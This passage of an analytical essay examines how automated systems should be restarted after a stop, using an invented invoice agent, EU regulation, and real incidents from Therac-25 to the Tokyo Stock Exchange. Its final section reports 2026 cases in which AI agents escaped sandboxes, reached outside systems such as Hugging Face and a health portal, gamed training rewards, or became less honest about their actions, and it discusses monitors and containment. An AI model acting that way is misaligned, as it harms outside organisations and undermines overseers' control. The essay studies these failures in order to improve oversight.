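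The rest of the article can be read as applying to restarts in a limited way. Overseers must be able to detect and address anomalies, and to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, which presumably includes declining to restart it. But a right to refuse is much weaker than a list of conditions that someone must meet before a restart. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which matters for a clerk who clears exceptions all day.

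The strictest clearance rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, not restarts. A system's user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The equivalent for invoices would be a second clerk who independently phones the supplier.

Even the stopping requirement is not in force yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, sets its start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably not be high-risk.

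The Omnibus treats machinery separately. It requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Regulation's existing health and safety requirements apply in full until then. A factory robot with AI will therefore be subject to explicit rules on restarting from January 2027, whereas Article 14 contains no such rules for software without moving parts.

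The AI Act does set a condition for resuming tests of high-risk systems under real conditions. After a serious incident, the provider must immediately reduce the risk, suspend the test until it has done so, or end the test, according to *Article 60*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text from before the 2026 amendments. This resembles the first question about any restart, whether the cause of the stop is gone, but the rule doesn't require the provider to check the saved state or what has already taken effect. For systems outside such rules, companies have to set their own conditions, as AI developers did when they paused systems in 2026.

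Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* recommends saving an agent's state at regular checkpoints and warns that "recovery is only safe if steps are idempotent". It rates the risk of ignoring the advice as high. Calls to outside services should carry idempotency keys, and the agent should change a stored record only if the record still meets a stated condition.

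AWS's advice fits recovery theory and the crash tests of agent frameworks. But AWS has a commercial interest in the steps it recommends, since they rely on its own products, and it gives no measurements of how well they work. The advice also covers only part of the problem, since a conditional change would still miss Saturday's payment, which nobody entered in the ledger. AWS tells developers to let old checkpoints expire, but to limit storage rather than to keep agents from acting on stale state. The guidance includes no step for a person to clear an exception and none for rechecking the outside world before resuming.

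AWS also advises against restarting a process from the beginning after a failure, because this repeats work. The advice makes sense for a long calculation, but less so when the saved state is out of date.

### Where agents differ from machines

Machine rules can rely on a few physical facts. A saw is usually safe when it isn't moving, so its designers can aim for a complete standstill. An agent that stops between paying an invoice and recording the payment leaves the books wrong, so it needs a defined stopping point as well as a way to stop.

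A machine's danger zone is a physical place, so an operator can often look for people there before restarting the machine. Where the operator can't see the whole zone, the European Union requires a warning signal that gives people time to leave or to prevent the start. An AI agent's actions may affect a bank account, a supplier's inbox or another department's records, which nobody can check from one spot. A message to the accounts department a few minutes before the agent makes a payment might serve a similar purpose.

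The biggest difference is memory. A saw doesn't restart with a plan it made before it stopped, so the machine rules contain little about stale state. For some systems, the Machinery Regulation does require manufacturers to make it possible to keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years, and data on the safety decisions of certain autonomous machines for one year. But these records exist only to demonstrate compliance if an authority asks, whereas someone restarting an agent needs the log immediately, as a reviewer does after a reactor trip. Rules for resuming trading on a stock exchange, such as Tokyo's, may be a closer model for handling stale state, since orders placed before the halt can still be waiting.

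How strict a company should be depends on what it could lose. An injury from a machine can be permanent, whereas a supplier will often return a duplicate payment. Separate holds and a check that blocks when it fails take so little effort in software that they make sense even for ordinary invoices. Removing all of an agent's access or holding a full review at every stop would be excessive for an 8,400-euro invoice. These measures would be easier to justify for an agent that can delete customer records or send confidential files, since nobody can reliably reverse those actions.

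## Accidents and outages that turned on a restart

The double payment is invented, but people and programs have restarted real processes with similar gaps in their knowledge. Four of the six cases below went wrong after something let a process continue. The other two, an outage at the Tokyo Stock Exchange and a software fault on a NASA spacecraft, are useful comparisons because the people in charge worked out the likely consequences before they decided.

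### One key to continue a radiation treatment

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, when the Therac-25 detected a fault, its computer either refused to start a treatment or, if one was under way, paused or suspended it. A suspension required a complete reset of the machine, according to *The Operator Interface*. After a pause, the operator only had to press "P" for "proceed", and the treatment continued with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it suspended the treatment.

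Some error messages on the operator's screen consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which stood for a channel in the machine's electronics.

An operator could therefore continue without finding out what had failed or how much radiation the patient had already received. Not knowing the dose was dangerous because radiation can't be taken back once it has been delivered. The limit of five presses gave some protection, but it didn't ensure that any continuation was safe, and even one could harm the patient. The machine also classified the severity of its own faults, so if the software mistook a dangerous fault for a minor one, the operator could still use the easy restart.

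Leveson and Turner describe the Therac-25 accidents as software-related. The proceed key made it quick and routine to continue treating a patient while the underlying fault was still there, but the key was not itself that fault.

The same problem arose over a longer period when hospitals kept using the machine after an accident. The Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985 in response to an overdose at a hospital in Hamilton. In December, a woman treated with it developed a striped pattern of reddened skin on her hip. The hospital continued her treatment, and Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after later accidents were understood. The machine had returned to use because someone had dealt with the suspected cause of the Hamilton accident, but the modification evidently hadn't removed whatever harmed her.

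### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped.

According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings that the US National Transportation Safety Board published in March, three other cars passed a school bus while a Waymo waited. The Waymo sent the company's remote assistance service this question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The bus's stop arms were still out when the Waymo drove past it, but there was no crash.

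The software had stopped correctly, but the human agent's answer led to a violation. The answer seems to have been wrong when the agent gave it, rather than going out of date before it arrived. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is still unclear what the agent could see and whether the passing traffic influenced the answer.

The car also treated the agent's answer as permission to go, though the question had only asked for a description of the bus. A more cautious design would compare the answer with the camera images and ask again if they disagree. That would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a parked bus whose lights the software had misread, which annoys people but rarely hurts them. Passing a bus that is loading can kill a child, so it seems reasonable to require more evidence for going than for waiting.

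Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update to fix their behavior around school buses, after Texas officials counted at least 19 cases that school year in which its cars illegally passed a school bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The car in the January incident used the generation of software that the recall covered. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March. The three incidents may have different causes, but an update to the driving software could not by itself have prevented the January one if the car would still defer to a mistaken human.

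### A clean restart that brought the error back

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) normally sets each listed security's first price of the day in an opening auction. On 24 January 2023, it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 securities.

The trouble began the evening before, when staff used the backup trading system during planned maintenance. They meant to shut it down afterwards but sent the shutdown commands to the primary system, which was already off, so the backup kept running. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described these events in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), which NYSE accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

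| Time | What happened | What staff believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 11 p.m. | An automatic health check of the backup failed, because the maintenance was unfinished and because the backup was running | Only the maintenance was to blame, so they marked the check as resolved |
| 12:19 a.m. | The primary began its start-of-day routine alongside the backup | The backup was off |
| 1:01 a.m. | The market's shared data feed began accepting connections. The backup got there first for 2,824 securities and sent leftover quotes with a price and quantity of zero | They hadn't noticed the quotes |
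| 1:48 a.m. | After alerts about mismatched messages, staff shut down the backup and restarted the primary | This dealt with the overlap |
| 2:20 a.m. | The primary finished restarting with its stored state erased, and reconnected to NYSE's other systems | They still didn't know about the quotes |
| 3:33 a.m. | Nothing further | All issues were resolved |
| 9:30 a.m. | The primary opened 2,824 securities without an auction | The opening was normal |

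The zero quotes mattered because, after a restart, the primary took any quote from NYSE that day as proof that the security's auction had taken place. In normal operation, it sends no quote for a security until after that auction. The shared feed had published the zero quotes, and another NYSE system had recorded all 2,824 securities as quoted. When the primary reconnected, that system sent it the record.

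A fresh start usually clears stale state, and the primary did erase what it had stored. But it then received the same false information from a system that nobody had restarted. Under the condition for consistent snapshots, the combined state was impossible because it included the effect of an auction but not the auction itself. The same thing could happen to an invoice agent if a company deleted the agent's checkpoint but left the wrong entry in a shared database that the agent uses to fill in its notes.

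Staff had found and corrected the original mistake by 1:48, so in one sense the cause was gone. But they hadn't asked what the backup had sent out while it was running. They had plenty of time to ask, since the market didn't open for another seven hours.

After the opening, trading paused in 84 securities whose first prices were far from the rest of the market. NYSE posted "STATUS: NORMAL" at 9:48 and discovered the missing auctions at about 10:09. Its staff had been monitoring whether each security was open for trading, and all of them were. NYSE cancelled more than 4,000 trades, paid over $5.77 million to members who claimed losses, and agreed to a $9 million penalty.

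In a statement that Markets Media (2023) published at the time, NYSE gave the root cause as a manual error involving the backup configuration. That is accurate, but on its own it would suggest little more than telling staff to be careful. The changes in the SEC's order go further:

- NYSE now checks directly that the auctions have run.
- The primary's startup includes a separate check that the backup is off.
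- The primary ignores information from the other system about NYSE-listed securities before 9:30, and NYSE later gave it its own database of completed auctions.
- Staff need a second approval before they can mark a failed health check as successful.

The last change is probably the weakest because it is the only one that depends on someone's attention. A second person who sees "failed because of maintenance" may well agree, just as Anthropic's testers agreed to most dangerous commands. The database is a recorded outcome in the strict sense because it stores whether the auction happened, which was previously inferred from a quote.

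### The backup that took up the same flight plan

A restart can also go wrong without any human decision. On 28 August 2023, the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers stopped, its backup took over, and the backup stopped too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of a flight plan arriving, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

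The flight plan, from Los Angeles to Paris, complied with the international rules. The software had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. It rejected two possible exit points because they weren't in the airline's original plan, then tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did include a DVL, but it referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the exit from British airspace long before the entry. It treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, so that controllers wouldn't receive wrong information.

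The backup then received the same plan, applied the same logic and reached the same result. According to Computer Weekly, investigators at NATS, which runs the service, concluded that the primary had acted as programmed and had not failed in the usual sense.

A backup greatly reduces the risk from faults that affect only one machine. If two machines each break down independently on one day in a thousand, both will be down together on about one day in a million. But if the cause is an input that both machines process in the same way, both will fail, and the chance of losing both is still one in a thousand. An agent framework that restarts a crashed agent on a new server, with the same checkpoint and the same invoice, gains as little from the new server as NATS did from its backup.

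With both systems down, staff typed in flight plans by hand and could manage about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a busy period. The review panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure, which supports the decision to have the software stop. But the failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

According to Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure*, an on-site engineer began checks immediately, but 34 minutes passed before anyone contacted a more senior colleague, whose login the system then couldn't readily verify. The automatic handover had taken seconds, but the plan for when it failed relied on someone being able to log in remotely.

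Afterwards, NATS added filters so that the same circumstances wouldn't stop the software again. Such filters work against combinations that engineers already understand. This failure had required four conditions to coincide, which had never happened on earlier days when the same flight operated. For problems nobody has met yet, a restarted process would do better to set aside the item it was handling when it stopped and carry on with the rest. An invoice agent that has crashed twice on the same invoice could send that invoice to the clerk and go on to the next. Controllers would still need the flight plan that was set aside, but staff could have entered one plan by hand far more easily than hundreds.

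### A day without trading in Tokyo

On 1 October 2020 the Tokyo Stock Exchange had a working system again by 9:26 a.m. but decided not to trade that day. Four outside directors of its parent company, Japan Exchange Group, examined the decision in the group's *Investigation Report* (2020). They relied on the exchange's own account of events but criticised how it had prepared.

At 7:04 a.m. a memory card failed in a storage device. A second device should have taken over, but a setting based on an outdated manual prevented the switch. At 8:36 the exchange announced that it would suspend trading from the opening. It then found that both its normal and its emergency methods of halting the market depended on the broken device, so at 8:54 staff cut the network connection to the brokers.

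That blocked new orders, but the trading system kept running. From 9:00 it matched the orders it had already received and created trade notices that it couldn't send. At 9:11 the exchange declared those trades invalid. Once the storage worked again, managers had two ways to resume.

| | Reconnect without a reboot | Reboot, then reconnect |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange's records | Contain invalid trades and prices that have moved because of them | Empty of orders and trades, with the morning's prices restored |
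| The brokers' records | Would show the invalid trades once the notices arrived | Would still show orders as sent, although the exchange no longer had them |
| Main difficulty | Brokers' systems and investors might act on trades that didn't count | Many brokers could not resend an order without a notice that the first had expired |

A reboot was the better option for the exchange's own system, but its managers also considered other firms' systems and asked brokers whether they could resend their orders. Those who said yes were all foreign securities firms and accounted for at most about 38% of trading value, below the 50% threshold in the exchange's contingency plan. Nobody had ever tried resuming trading after a reboot, even in a test. At 11:45 the exchange announced that it would stay closed for the day. It replaced the faulty hardware, arranged extra monitoring with its supplier, Fujitsu,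 and traded normally on 2 October.

The directors considered the decision reasonable but concluded that the exchange might have reopened the same day if it had written and tested a procedure beforehand. Japan's financial regulator also found the rules for resuming insufficient, according to Markets Media's *Japan Exchange Group Issued Business Improvement Orders*.

The report traces the problem to how the exchange stopped. Cutting the network left the brokers and the exchange with different records of the morning, which a normal halt would have avoided. A company that stops an invoice agent by blocking its network connection could create the same problem. The agent may go on preparing payments and marking invoices as handled while nothing reaches the bank, and someone then has to reconcile the agent's records with the bank's before the agent can resume.

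The exchange spent the following months agreeing on rules with brokers. According to Japan Exchange Group's *Trading resumption through a system reboot*, a reboot cancels all orders, and brokers normally have to resend them. Trades that the exchange processed normally before the failure, and reported to a broker, stay valid. Prices start again from that morning's base. A company could set similar rules in advance for its agent's payments, specifying whether queued and bank-confirmed payments survive a restart and who has to repeat those that don't.

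Under the rules, the exchange can also resume before every broker has reconnected, as long as enough of them can take part (The Japan Times, 2021). Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Proposed Revision to "Contingency Plan with Regard to Trading* (2021) keeps the 50% mark as a general guide, with ordinary investors' ability to participate as another factor. The plan guarantees at least 15 minutes for taking orders and 15 minutes for trading.

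Rebooting took two and a half hours, according to Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of 3rd Meeting* (2021). The two quarter-hour minimums brought the total to three hours, and the market then closed at 3 p.m., so a reboot had to start by about noon. On 1 October the exchange spent most of the time between the repair and noon asking brokers a question it could have settled months earlier.

Written rules don't guarantee that a restart will work. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of 5th Meeting* (2021) noted that the rules would take effect in April, but that resuming after a reboot would probably remain difficult until the supporting systems and tests were complete. At the later meeting, a participant warned that drills tend to become a formality as staff change.

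### A new run with the bug still there

At 11 a.m. on Monday 17 May 1999, NASA began testing Remote Agent on the Deep Space 1 probe. The AI system planned and carried out the spacecraft's activities with only general direction from the ground. During its first day, it resolved a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not told the ion engine to shut down as expected, according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999). Parts of the software were still running.

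The team paused the experiment that afternoon, after it had met 70% of its objectives. McHale reports that the engineers didn't yet know what was wrong. They used the system's own list of possible causes to trace the fault to a timing error when two parts of the program exchanged information. They judged that the error would be easy to fix in the coming months and that they could safely finish the week's tests without changing the software.

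They asked Remote Agent for a new plan instead of continuing from where it had stopped, and let it control the spacecraft for six more hours on Friday 21 May, according to Energy Daily. This was enough to complete the programme. JPL, the NASA laboratory that helped run the test, announced the result in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

It may seem careless to restart a system with a known bug. Judging only by the flight, the risk was also considerable. The software had run for about 20 hours before the team saw the problem. If such errors occurred at random at a rate of one in 20 hours, the chance of another within six hours would be

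$$1 - e^{-6/20} \approx 26\%$$

One failure is too little data to estimate a failure rate, and engineers who understood the timing error may have had good reason to expect a much lower rate. But the decision was defensible even if the rate was 26%. The team had lost time to the first failure but had been able to take over. A second would probably have ended the test. A hurried patch, though, could have introduced a new fault that nobody understood, on a spacecraft millions of miles away.

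The runtime assurance rule for drones similarly allows control to return to faulty software if something reliable can take over again in time. The team roughly met that condition by keeping the run short and watching it. The same decision would be much harder to justify for an invoice agent if a known bug occasionally makes it pay twice, because the harm is done before anyone can step in.

These accounts come from NASA or from journalists who relied on its statements, and they describe a success. An outside investigator might have looked harder at whether the team was lucky.

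### Which of the six questions went unasked

The table compares the cases by the six questions from the invoice example. "Unasked" means the process continued without any sign that a person or program had checked. A dash means the question made little difference in that case or can't be answered from the published facts.

| Question | Therac-25 | Waymo | New York | UK air traffic | Tokyo | Remote Agent |
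|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cause gone? | Unasked | Wrong answer | Partly answered | Unasked | Asked | Asked, bug accepted |
| What has already taken effect? | Unasked | – | Unasked | – | Asked | – |
| Do the saved parts belong together? | – | – | Unasked | – | Asked | Old plan dropped |
| Is the world still as assumed? | – | Apparently unasked | Unasked | – | Asked | New plan made |
| Does the clearance cover the next action? | – | Unasked | – | – | – | Asked |
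| How much autonomy returns, under what watch? | Limited to five presses | – | Unasked | Unasked | Asked | Asked, six hours |

For Therac-25 the entries concern the single-key restart, for New York the restart at 1:48 a.m., and for Britain the handover to the backup.

In every case that went badly, there was a problem with the first question, but knowing the cause seems to be useful mainly because it shows what else to check. In New York, staff identified the running backup and shut it down, but the auctions still failed because of what it had already sent. By contrast, the Remote Agent team left the bug in place, and the run succeeded.

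Errors on the second question were the least visible. A fault in a running system often triggers an alarm, as one did in New York at about 1:48 a.m. The zero quotes had no effect that staff traced to them until the market had been open for over half an hour.

Other readers could fill in some cells differently. For example, the New York staff who marked the health check as resolved arguably cleared more than they had examined, which would put "unasked" in the fifth row. The table also favours Tokyo, where managers asked nearly every question and a day of trading was lost as a result, though nobody knows whether a reboot would have gone badly. All the entries benefit from hindsight, because investigators who know what happened look for the check that would have made a difference.

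### How often restarts go well

These cases don't show how often restarts succeed, because uneventful restarts don't produce official reports. New York's systems start up for every trading day, and Waymo's remote agents presumably answer many questions correctly. Some failed restarts don't produce official reports either. The first failed automatic shutdown at Salem looked like a success because an operator had acted at almost the same moment.

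Without the uneventful cases, it's impossible to calculate how much a skipped check adds to the risk. Let $a$ be the share of bad restarts in which nobody asked a certain question, and $b$ the share of good restarts in which nobody asked it. Skipping the question is then associated with odds of a bad restart that are higher by a factor of

$$\frac{a\,(1-b)}{b\,(1-a)}$$

Suppose accident reports show that $a$ is 75%. If people also skip the question in 75% of good restarts, the factor is 1, and asking makes no apparent difference. If they skip it in only 25%, the factor is 9, but the accident reports would be the same.

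Collecting more outages only improves the estimate of $a$. In 2022, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, asked one of its committees to draw lessons from recent outages at trading venues. Comparing outages can reveal common patterns, but it leaves out the days when an exchange stopped, restarted and had no further trouble.

A company can collect the missing half for its own agents by logging every resume, including the uneventful ones, with the checks that ran and a later comparison of the bank's records with the invoices. If 300 resumes in a row cause no double payments, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided that conditions stay similar. An agent that resumes ten times a day would reach 300 in a month. That result would still be consistent with a double payment about every ten days, so a month without one would not prove that the checks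 are unnecessary.

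## How AI developers restarted paused systems in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of several restarts in 2026, after their models took unauthorised actions. Most of these models were still in development, and many were in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Restoring a training checkpoint brings back the model itself, including any unwanted behaviour it has learned, whereas the invoice agent's checkpoint restores notes and a plan.

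None of the restarts simply put everything back.

| What stopped | What the company did first | What came back | What stayed off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | New tests, more training, a monitor for whole sessions, a replay of old failures | Limited internal access, before 20 July | Wider access |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models, after an incident in July | Stronger isolation and monitoring, more evidence of alignment | Smaller runs after two weeks, the largest on 28 August | Some small experimental runs |
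| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, after 20 September | Break-out attempts by its own agents, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | Both, on 1 October | Live internet access, and the model involved |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | A monitor that blocks actions, sturdier isolation, rules for outside testers | Internal and outside evaluations, by 31 August | Internet access, unless a test needs it |
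| Anthropic: riskier RL environments | A similar monitor | Most RL training, by 31 August | Environments awaiting manual review or a newer monitor |

Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves, which had an interest in showing that they restarted carefully.

### One workload at a time

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to better-protected machines.

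OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. This order was sensible, though small runs can't reveal every problem. OpenAI had already found with the long-running model that tests designed around earlier models gave little warning of a model that kept trying when it met a restriction, because the earlier models usually gave up.

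OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). (OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra.) Some small experimental runs were still on hold, so the order didn't depend on size alone. The requirements included isolation designed to hold even if one part was compromised, and monitoring of all RL training that uses tools. Neither of the two posts gives a threshold for restarting, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strict the requirements were.

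OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. A company that does this much monitoring every day will eventually want to reduce it, and it would be better to decide in advance what evidence would justify doing so.

Anthropic's cyber evaluations came closest to a full restart. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models had reached real computer systems during tests by outside organisations. Anthropic stopped the outside evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. Before resuming, it installed a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched the records of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox, but it found faulty configurations that models had used, and it was still correcting them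 when it published the post. As with Remote Agent, the work resumed under closer supervision with known faults remaining.

Outside testers now have to verify the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second statement was false in the incidents, and Anthropic thinks it may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. Similarly, in a resumed agent's notes, "don't pay without checking the ledger" is more reliable after a weekend than "nobody has paid this", which may no longer be true.

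### Trying the old failures again

Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

Replaying a situation is a natural way to test a repair, but it is a weaker test for a language model than for ordinary software. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't always attempt the same thing twice and that the reconstructed situations were imperfect. If the problem doesn't recur in the replay, that may be only because the model happened to do something else.

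The severity ratings are also somewhat doubtful. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on that machine, but the command timed out. A low-severity rating seems generous, because luck, rather than the safeguards, prevented the damage. The reviewers at Salem faced the same difficulty when an operator's quick reaction hid a failed shutdown system.

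OpenAI built a test of what Astra does after an automatic reviewer refuses one of its actions. The model can end the task, look for a safer way, retry something similar or try to get around the reviewer, and the last two count as failures. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Another test offered a tempting shortcut through surrounding systems. Astra never tried to take it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried 56% of the time.

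Such results apply only to the model version tested. Later in September, OpenAI dropped the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the new model was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. A company that replaces its invoice agent's model during a pause can't rely on the old model's test results.

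### Going back three days or starting a new run

In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, had begun to game its rewards. For instance, it added many caveats to its answers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments (the tasks and surroundings in which the model trains) and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour.

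After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to put the model involved back into training and planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. For GPT-6.1 Astra, however, it hopes to use the same base model for further RL, which in effect means going back to a checkpoint from before the RL stage.

How far back to go depends on whether the developer can tell when the fault appeared. Let $k$ be the days of training that a rollback loses, $N$ the days that a new run loses, $q$ the chance that the older checkpoint already has the fault, and $H$ the cost of meeting the fault again, measured in days of training. A new run is better if

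$$N < k + qH$$

Suppose a rollback loses 3 days and a new run loses 60. If a recurrence would only force the company to start the new run later, the loss from a recurrence, $H$, is about 60 days, and starting the new run immediately makes sense only when the probability of recurrence after a rollback, $q$, exceeds 95%. If a recurrence could harm outsiders and $H$ is 1,000, the new run makes sense once $q$ exceeds about 6%. Anthropic knew when its problem began and had seen it only in training, so a short rollback was reasonable. OpenAI's model had reached an outside service, which makes its slower choice easier to understand.

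The formula assumes that the new run won't develop the same fault, but an experiment by Anthropic suggests that it might. The company trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model attacked outside systems to complete its task. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Restarting training with unchanged environments could therefore produce the same fault again.

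Anthropic had already tried to clean up its environments in April, when it froze all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass a new review before returning to training. This is better than requiring only that the owner has fixed the problem, although it still depends on the reviewers.

### Alarms that people cleared too easily

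Anthropic found that its automatic monitors had correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system detected this about 15 minutes later and a human reviewer began work three minutes after that. The run ended only after about two and a half hours.

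Under a rule OpenAI set in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the company's most serious alerts about it is false. Mediafax doesn't give the priority of the September alert, so staff may not have broken this rule. Either way, the limit is weak because it relies on a person to act when it runs out. OpenAI has since revised its procedures for intervening. Pausing a training run unnecessarily only wastes some computing time, so it would make sense for software to pause the run automatically unless someone clears the alert in time.

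The possible loss from the invoice agent depends on how long it takes for payments to stop, not just on the few minutes until someone looks. At the earlier limit of 25,000 euros an hour, the company could lose 62,500 euros in two and a half hours, which is more than the 50,000 it could bear.

OpenAI also found that it had misread some alerts. When an agent hadn't obtained the information it wanted, OpenAI had sometimes taken this as a sign that the agent's attempt to reach outside had failed, even though requests had gone out. The clerk would make the same mistake by concluding from a missing receipt that the agent had sent no payment.

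### What OpenAI restarted on 1 October

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of its own agents tried to break out of the research environments during the pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, then resumed RL training and internal use of its most capable models.

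OpenAI concluded that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it. There could still be difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. If an agent used one of the latter, safety would depend on how quickly somebody stopped the run.

Live internet access was the main thing that stayed off. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* sets out an "offline world" for training, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as a stored collection of web material. OpenAI plans to restore live access when better safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that the company didn't explain what those safeguards would be. Removing access is probably the strongest single condition in any of these restarts, because it limits the harm even if the model still has the fault. A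 company can't apply the same condition to an agent whose job is to pay people, but it could let the agent draft payments and have somebody else send them.

OpenAI didn't yet know everything its agents had done, and its review of their past activity was to take several months. In June, one agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal, although the authorities said it had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September. By 23 October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

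Restarting before the review was complete was easier to justify for isolated training than it would be for agents with wide access. There was arguably no need to wait, because training offline doesn't make past intrusions any worse. But the review could uncover kinds of failure that the repairs don't address.

### Safety cases as a condition

Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI described this as an aspiration and was still working on the framework, so the October restart can hardly have met a finished standard.

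OpenAI's proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, it includes records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, and an alert that calls a person and automatically pauses the affected run. The records would help establish what has already taken effect, and the alert might have shortened the delay on 20 September. The guidelines apply only to RL training, not to the models that employees and customers use.

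By November, the requirement had become broader. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before it can be released. Each review covers the safeguards as well as the model, because each stage depends on different safeguards. For example, a model that was safe in a sealed environment may not be safe with an employee's passwords.

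One practical advantage of a safety case over a list of completed repairs is that it must explain why the repairs are sufficient, so a reader can find the weak step. For the invoice agent, a single page might be enough. It would state that the bank shows no payment, that the lookup covered manual transfers, and that the payment service will reject a duplicate. Someone who knew about Saturday would immediately see which claim was false. But this works only if a reader has both the knowledge to spot the error and the authority to object.

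### Who decides that the developer is ready

In each of these cases, the developer itself decided whether to restart. OpenAI says that its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Neither is independent in the way that the nuclear regulator was when Salem's operator wanted to restart the plant.

There are reasons to trust the developers somewhat. They know their systems best, and both made considerable sacrifices to keep systems switched off. OpenAI also gave up a release. Both companies could have done less if they had only wanted to look careful.

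The record is mixed. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August under requirements it considered sufficient, and 23 days later an agent in training reached an outside service. The agent may not have been part of that run, but the new controls were meant to protect research environments in general. OpenAI restarted again on 1 October and disclosed the restart on 23 October, so nobody outside the company could question the decision beforehand.

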